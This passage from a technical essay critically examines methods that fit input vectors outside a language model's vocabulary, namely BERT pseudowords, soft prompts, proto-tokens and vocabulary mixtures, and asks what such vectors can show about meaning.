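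Africa and Holmes ran this control by asking each frozen model for one-word meanings of the token trained on reckless sports advice, collecting 90 answers per model. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", but "risky", "careless" and "negligence" also appeared. Gemma's main answers were "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", similar to its answers for an untrained copy of "thing". The descriptions therefore ranged from partly right to unrelated, although the token worked in the fine-tuned versions of all three models.

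The starting vector doesn't explain every case. Park and colleagues started from the vector for "general", and Mistral described the neologism for short answers as "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". "Momentary" and "fleeting" refer to time, but the training examples had nothing to do with time. The vector may have moved towards the existing word "short" and taken on more than one of its senses.

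Mistral also produced made-up words such as "poornessily" when asked about the neologism for schoolchildren. Park and colleagues suggest that these were attempts at the new token itself. They had allowed the model to output that token, whereas Hewitt and colleagues had blocked it.

Sometimes a word that seems wrong to people passes the substitution test. Hewitt and colleagues call these words machine-only synonyms, and their main example is "lack". When they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the one-sentence neologism, its reply listed "lack" and included the claim that the neologism was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When they then added "Give me a lack answer" after questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the average length of the training answers.

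The word also worked in a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The two models come from the same company and may share training data, so a test on an unrelated model would be more informative.

Any odd word in that position might shorten the answers. The other synonyms on Gemma's lists provide a partial check. "Record" left the length unchanged at 42.8 sentences and "citation" reduced it only to 37.1, so not every noun has the effect. "Lack" may work because a request for a "lack answer" could suggest an answer with something missing. "Detailed" is a sensible synonym for the long-answer neologism, yet it made the answers slightly shorter.

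Similar problems arise with vectors from inside a model. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) warn that a plausible description of an inserted vector may not match what the vector contains, because the model can follow familiar word associations instead of the vector as it writes. Their method therefore has the model propose candidate phrases, computes an internal vector for each, and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors agree with the original. A pseudoword could be checked similarly by putting candidate words in its place and comparing the resulting contextual representations.

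### Making soft prompts readable

Instead of translating a finished prompt, one can try to train a prompt that is readable from the start. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, set two requirements for this. A prompt is faithful if the text formed by its nearest tokens reflects what the vectors do, for example by performing equally well on the task. It is scrutable if a person can understand that text. They measured the second property by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable:

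$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

The simplest way to guarantee faithfulness is to allow only real tokens. Patel and colleagues tried two such methods. The first keeps a continuous vector but calculates each gradient at the nearest token. On a set of yes/no questions, it reached 38% accuracy, the same as with no prompt, while an ordinary soft prompt reached 62%.

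The second method, RLPrompt, trains a small network to choose the words of the prompt. Patel and colleagues added a penalty for high perplexity and tested the resulting prompts on the two-class film reviews. Accuracy fell from 81% to 71% for five-word prompts and from 78% to 69% for 15-word prompts. When they optimised perplexity alone, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

They describe this as a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, but the penalty did not make the prompts interpretable. One prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" without the penalty and "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" with it. One of the longer prompts mostly repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State", which is predictable but has nothing to do with film reviews. The experiment therefore shows that lowering perplexity reduces accuracy in this set-up, but how much accuracy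 a readable prompt would lose remains unknown.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate soft prompts into text, leaving the soft prompts unchanged. They trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for hundreds of tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained a second copy of Llama to produce the written instruction for a task from its soft prompt, using 539 tasks and ten paraphrases of each instruction.

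Kongsomjit and colleagues tested the translations by using them as ordinary prompts on new tasks and scoring the outputs from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and the translations scored 0.22, or 32% of the soft prompts' score. An earlier method called InSPEcT, which inserts the soft prompt's internal vectors into a request for a description, reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

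Much of the loss may come from the limits of written instructions rather than from errors in translation. On the training tasks, the original written instructions scored only about 0.2, so even a perfect translation into such an instruction would lose most of the soft prompt's performance. Each soft prompt was trained on 450 examples, and a general description of the task may leave out some of what it gained from them, such as the exact form of the answers.

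The translator can't supply the missing part, because its training texts describe the task and not how the model solves it. The translator also sometimes produces a fluent instruction for the wrong task, and a reader who saw only that instruction would have no reason to doubt it. For example, given a soft prompt for classifying film reviews into five classes, it described sorting messages into invitations, requests to share a post, and information.

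## Whether vectors outside the vocabulary are valid inputs

During training, BERT received only vectors from its embedding table, so a pseudoword is a kind of input it never received. Karidi and colleagues raise this objection themselves in an appendix, writing that pseudowords break the "discrete-contract". If BERT is only a masked language model, one could argue that its outputs are meaningful only when its inputs follow the rules of its training.

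The paper gives two arguments for allowing vectors outside the vocabulary. First, BERT can also be seen as a sentence encoder, a function from sequences of strings to sequences of vectors, and on this view nothing confines it to a discrete space. Second, researchers already depart from BERT's intended use when they apply contextual representations to tasks other than masked prediction, such as tagging parts of speech, aligning languages or predicting brain activity.

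The encoder view doesn't settle much, because an encoder of this kind still takes strings as input. Only its outputs are vectors. BERT's formulas do accept any vector, but training shaped them only through vocabulary vectors. Suppose a model has to learn the values 0, 1 and 2 at the points 0, 1 and 2, and its function is

$$f(x) = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

Every value of $c$ fits the data perfectly. At $x=1.5$ the function gives $1.5-0.375c$, which is 1.5 for $c=0$ and 0 for $c=4$. Training methods often favour smooth functions, so a small $c$ may be more likely, but one has to check this for each model.

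The second reply compares two unlike cases. When researchers use BERT's representations to tag parts of speech, BERT processes ordinary text and they train a second model on its output vectors, so both models receive the kind of input they were trained on. In a pseudoword experiment, the new vector goes into a model whose weights can't adapt to it. Soft prompts are a closer precedent. They show that vectors outside the vocabulary can be useful inputs, but not that such vectors have a meaning people would recognise.

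Both replies therefore leave the objection standing, but the objection doesn't show that the BERT results are wrong either.

### What training covers near a token

BERT adds each input vector to a position vector and a segment vector, and its layers receive only the normalised sum. With 28,996 tokens, 512 positions and two segments, the vocabulary gives about 30 million possible sums. Some vectors outside the vocabulary give one of the same sums. For example, if $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector for "in", then $\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{p}_7-\mathbf{p}_4$ at position 4 gives the same sum as "in" at position 7. Distance from the embedding table is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

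Training also blurs these points. BERT uses dropout, which sets each component of the normalised sum to zero with probability 0.1 and divides the others by 0.9. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector before dropout and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ the vector after it. If no single component dominates,

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) \approx \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95, \qquad \frac{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert} \approx \sqrt{0.1 + 0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2} \approx 0.33$$

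The layers are therefore trained on vectors scattered about 18 degrees from each normalised sum. The smallest step in the perturbation test was 37 degrees, and it started from a pseudoword rather than a real token.

Dropout also trains the model to make the same prediction throughout the cloud. This makes BERT robust to small random displacements, but does not train it to assign different meanings to different parts of the cloud. The displacements rarely point towards another word, because their typical component in any given direction is about 1% of the vector's length.

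Each token's input vector changed during BERT's training, so the layers received many different vectors for the same token. The layers' weights changed too, so the final weights only had to work with each token's most recent vectors, which lie close together because the learning rate fell steadily towards the end of training.

Robinson and colleagues point out that a transformer in a language model acts only on the vocabulary's points, not on the whole vector space as researchers usually assume. They estimate that these points spread out in roughly 53 dimensions around the token "#" in GPT-2. If the surroundings of "in" in BERT were similar and fairly flat, only about 7% of the squared length of a random displacement (53 out of 768 dimensions) would lie in directions where neighbouring tokens are found. The random directions in the perturbation test would then mostly lead away from all real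 words, and the sense voids found there would be weak evidence about the space between words.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

The objection has a different force depending on what one wants to conclude from a pseudoword.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Some input vector drives the frozen model to a chosen state | A small distance between that state and the model's actual state |
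| The same state arises on ordinary text | A comparison with the model's states on many real sentences, at every layer |
| The region of input space is organised by meaning | Agreement between random starts, between nearby vectors and across new contexts, compared with controls that have the same information |

Whether a vector can produce a given state in the model depends on the network's formulas, not on the rule that inputs come from the vocabulary. The 2021 paper's evidence that a vector can do this is indirect, because the paper does not report the final distances from the target state.

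The loss only partly ensures that the model's state is an ordinary one. The target comes from a real sentence, so a perfect fit gives a natural output vector at the focus token. But the loss doesn't constrain the earlier layers or the other positions, so the model could produce that vector through unusual intermediate vectors. Once "October" is masked, there is no target. To check whether the state is ordinary, one could record the vector at "in" in every layer while the pseudoword is in place, and measure its distance from the vectors for "in" in thousands of real sentences.

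A region could be organised by meaning even if no text ever leads there. The interpolations between "apples" and "bananas" point in this direction, and Marro and colleagues report another example. They changed the attention formula so that each token has a duration $d_j$, which multiplies its weight:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{d_j\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m d_m\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

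Every token in ordinary text has a duration of 1. The researchers gave Llama 3 a sentence consisting of the word "apple" four times, asked how many fruits it mentioned, and gradually reduced the duration of the four tokens. Each number from 1 to 4 became the most likely answer at some duration, although the researchers had expected either "4" throughout or nonsense. In 200 counting tasks of this kind, the models gave almost three times as many different answers as they would have if duration made no difference.

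So a frozen model can respond in an orderly way to an input that no text produces. This input is only mildly unusual, though, because shortening a token only lowers the attention it gets relative to the rest of the prompt, and attention weights routinely vary in ordinary text. An arbitrary vector of 768 numbers can differ from the vocabulary in many more ways.

### Two vectors that reproduce a text

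The hardest case for any argument from a good fit comes from Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. They gave frozen left-to-right models an input made of only two trained vectors, which they call proto-tokens:

$$[\,\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{m}, \mathbf{m}, \dots, \mathbf{m}\,]$$

They adjusted $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ until the model predicted the corresponding token of a chosen text at each position, so that it produced the whole text in one pass. In the experiments of Kuratov and colleagues, the model also received the earlier tokens of the text when predicting each new one.

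The table gives the longest texts, in tokens, that three of the models reproduced with at least 99% accuracy when each text had its own pair of vectors.

| Model | Random words | Fan fiction published after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 90 | 128 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 512 | 724 |

Gradient descent can find a single vector that, when repeated as input, makes a model predict hundreds of unrelated words in a row, drawn at random from a list of 100,000. No ordinary text would lead a model to do this, so reaching a target is weak evidence that the target or the vector reflects any natural structure.

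With one vector repeated at every position, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced only 45% of the tokens in two-token texts. Llama has no position vectors in its input, and position affects only the attention weights. If all inputs are equal, attention averages identical values, so every position has the same output in every layer and the model predicts the same token everywhere. It can't get both tokens of a text right unless they are the same. Because repeating the vector causes this failure, the result doesn't show how much one vector can hold or that a lone pseudoword is harmless. Kuratov's single vectors held between 65 and 792 tokens of random words, depending on the model.

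A pseudoword has to match a whole vector, whereas a proto-token only has to make the right token the most likely one at each position. We also know in advance that the pseudoword's target can be reached, because the ordinary vector for "in" reaches it. A useful control would be to fit a vector at the position of "in" to an unsuitable target, such as the last-layer vector of "piano" from another sentence. If the search got as close to that target as to the real one, we could conclude very little from a small distance.

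Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, examined what the two vectors contain. For each text, they made six versions with typing errors and nine paraphrases, fitted a pair of vectors to each version on Llama-3.2-1B, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. The $\mathbf{m}$ vectors of related versions formed visible clusters, but the $\mathbf{e}$ vectors clustered only weakly. They suggest this is because many pairs work well and the random starting point determines which one the search finds.

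They then tried to force $\mathbf{e}$ to be meaningful. They initialised it with another model's vector for the text's meaning and added a penalty for moving away from that vector's direction. With a small penalty, the model still reproduced most texts, but the similarity between $\mathbf{e}$ and the meaningful vector ended near zero. A larger penalty raised the similarity but made the reconstruction much worse. The test is harsh because the meaningful vector came from a different model, and there is no particular reason why Llama's input space should use the same directions.

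Bondarenko and colleagues succeeded with a weaker constraint, which required only that the similarities between the $\mathbf{e}$ vectors of different texts match the similarities between the texts' meanings. The match improved considerably and reconstruction stayed accurate. But they used batches of six texts, which have only 15 pairwise similarities, while each vector has about two thousand components. The result mostly shows how much the vectors can vary and still reconstruct their texts. If researchers can impose a pattern of similarities on fitted vectors with little loss of accuracy, then finding such a pattern isn't strong evidence that the model itself uses it.

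Mezentsev and Oseledets found, however, that vectors fitted to the same text from different starting points were almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. The straight line between two solutions for the same text did not consist of solutions, but a curved path did. The longest of these paths was 1.2 times as long as the straight line. Mezentsev and Oseledets call the paths nearly linear, although a symmetrical arc of that length bulges by about 30% of the distance between its ends. A region of this shape is connected but not convex. If the region for a word sense in BERT is similar, one would expect the average of several pseudowords to fail, as it did.

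### Shifts that leave the nearest token unchanged

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, found that a model's behaviour can change a lot even when its input vectors stay close to those of real tokens. They adjusted the input vectors of a prompt to make the model's continuation less toxic, as measured by an external scoring service. They estimated the direction of improvement by adding random noise to the vectors and scoring the results. They then took a few small steps and stopped when the toxicity score fell below 0.5.

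Adjusting the input vectors of 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text reduced the average toxicity of the most toxic of three GPT-2 Large continuations from 0.59 to 0.16. The adjustment took about three steps on average. In every case, the token nearest to each adjusted vector was still the original one.

Part of the improvement may come from selection, because the search scores actual continuations and stops when it finds an acceptable one. Random shifts of the same size with the same stopping rule might also do fairly well. Either way, the output depends on where a vector lies within its token's region.

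These shifts may also be larger than they seem, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, the nearest token is a very coarse measure of how far a vector has moved. If 50,000 token vectors had equal length and random directions, a random displacement would have to be several times as long as the vector itself before another token became the nearest. Real token vectors are more alike, so a smaller displacement would be enough, but an unchanged nearest token still doesn't imply a tiny shift.

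As with soft prompts, checking the nearest token can't validate a pseudoword. However, the continuations remained fairly fluent, with perplexity rising from 4.1 to 5.5, so input vectors moderately far from the vocabulary don't stop a model from working. Saglam and Kalogerias also varied how far the vectors could turn from the originals, and tighter limits made the text more fluent but also more toxic.

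### Interventions on internal vectors

Researchers who study models by changing their internal vectors face the same objection. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common methods and found that all of them move the vectors away from those that occur naturally. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researchers want to conclude.

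The shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the later layers. In BERT, for example, adding the same constant to every component of an input vector leaves the output exactly unchanged. The shift is more dangerous when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that has four inputs and three units. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' total activity is positive. Natural class A inputs activate either unit 1 or unit 2, and class B inputs activate none. Suppose a researcher takes the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the classes. The network assigns the result, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), to class A, but the activity comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The experiment therefore seems to confirm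 a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, even though the network classified this input by a different mechanism from the one it uses for natural inputs.

A pseudoword could mislead in the same way. The months that BERT predicts after "The event is in" might depend on a pathway that BERT doesn't use when it processes "in October". The masked predictions alone can't rule this out.

Grant and colleagues also warn about dormant changes, which have no effect in some contexts but alter behaviour in others. The pseudoword method relies on a dormant change, whose effect appears only after masking. But the method may also introduce unintended dormant changes, which could explain why a pseudoword for "for" often gives incoherent predictions in a new sentence. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the vectors and test it in several contexts.

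*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contains a good example of such a report. The researchers changed Gemma 3's internal vectors at one position to see whether the model's expressed confidence changed. They measured how much the vectors changed in direction and length, compared this with the natural variation over 3,000 trials, and repeated everything at the next position as a control. The vectors moved about equally far at both positions, but the effects on confidence were very different, so general disruption couldn't explain the result.

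The BERT experiments include a rough control. The same procedure produced pseudowords from "The event is in October" and "The event is in London", and both lie outside the vocabulary, yet the first gives times and the second gives cities. BERT would have no reason to treat them differently if it were merely reacting to a strange input. I think this is the best answer to the simplest form of the objection, although it doesn't rule out hidden pathways or leftover information about the cue.

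### Starts, lengths, contexts and positions

The easiest way to make pseudoword experiments more convincing is to report the results from all the random starts instead of only the one with the lowest loss. If five vectors fitted to the same sentence give similar masked predictions, the result doesn't depend on a lucky start. Researchers can also check whether, after the first layer normalisation, these vectors are closer to each other than to vectors fitted to another sense. Mezentsev and Oseledets made a similar comparison for texts.

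It also helps to control the vector's length. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a simple way to do this for image generators, where a trained vector stands for a particular subject. It writes the vector as

$$\mathbf{e} = m^*\mathbf{v}, \qquad \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert = 1$$

with $m^*$ fixed, for example at the average length of the vocabulary's vectors, so that the search can change only the direction.

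The length of an input vector matters in BERT because the model adds a position vector to it. Input vectors that produce the same output at one position can give sums of very different lengths. If the sum is 20 times as long as usual, a change of position vector has only a twentieth of its usual weight, so BERT treats a word that has moved almost as if it were still in its old place. A search that starts from a long random vector can easily end at such a solution. Before fixing the length, one should subtract the mean of the vector's components, since adding the same number to every component can increase the length without changing the output.

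Testing the vector in new contexts and at new positions would reveal this kind of problem. To test new contexts, one can fit the vector on some sentences, choose the stopping point on a second set and measure accuracy on a third. Adding "Next year" to the start of the example moves "in" from position 4 to position 6, but it also changes the context. It is cleaner to keep the sentence and shift all its position vectors by the same number of places, which the software allows. A control with the same information about the cue is still necessary, because a vector could pass all these tests even if its predictions came from the cue.

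### Mixtures of vocabulary vectors

A stricter precaution is to allow only weighted averages of real token vectors. The usual technique is the softmax relaxation, which Skapars and colleagues use in their text recovery method. It gives every vocabulary entry $w$ an adjustable number $a_w$ and computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_w \pi_w\,\mathbf{e}_w, \qquad \pi_w = \frac{\exp(a_w/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(a_v/\tau)}$$

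The weights $\pi_w$ are positive and sum to one, so $\mathbf{z}$ remains a mixture however gradient descent adjusts the numbers $a_w$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. If two tokens have the numbers 1 and 0.9, their weights are about 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 1. At 0.05, the temperature that Skapars and colleagues used for their small model, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12.

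The search then has 28,996 variables for BERT instead of 768. It can also get stuck more easily, because the gradient for a token shrinks along with its weight, so a token that has almost disappeared from the mixture is unlikely to return. This may be one reason the method of Skapars and colleagues did better than a free search only when it steadily pulled the variables towards zero. Without that pull, exact recovery fell from 79.5% to 20.0%.

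Researchers disagree about whether the mixtures used in soft thinking count as normal inputs. Wu and colleagues write that a mixture stays within the manifold of the model's input space, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Soft Thinking* (2025), which introduced the method, concedes that mixtures are outside the training distribution of current models, which have trained only on discrete tokens. It adds that mixtures can make the output unstable, especially in long chains of reasoning. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) links this instability to mixtures that spread their weight over many tokens.

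The concession seems right to me. A curved surface doesn't contain the straight lines between its points, and Robinson and colleagues found that token vectors don't even form a smooth surface. A mixture of two inputs with the same meaning can also lose that meaning, as happens in the toy network of Grant and colleagues. Its two class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

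Spread-out mixtures also tend to be short vectors, like the averaged pseudowords, which gives the position vector too much influence. Concentrated mixtures avoid this, but the model may then respond almost entirely to the largest component. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) calls this the "greedy pitfall", and it would make the pseudoword little more than an existing word.

The restriction to mixtures of vocabulary vectors is also weaker than it looks. Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, these mixtures almost certainly fill a region that extends in all 768 dimensions, so the search can still move in every direction and store details of the cue. Many different sets of weights produce the same vector inside this region, so one can't just read the vector's meaning from its weights. The trivial solution also remains, since the ordinary vector for "in" is a mixture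 with all its weight on one token.

Restricting the vector to mixtures of a few related words, say 20 prepositions other than "in", would avoid several of these problems. The vector would then have 19 free directions instead of 768, which leaves much less room for details about "October". If the 20 prepositions' vectors are linearly independent, the weights are also unique, so a large weight on "during" would be easy to interpret. Such a mixture might not get close to the target. But if it did, and BERT then predicted months and seasons in sentences not used in the fit, this would be much better evidence for a temporal region than an unrestricted pseudoword can give.
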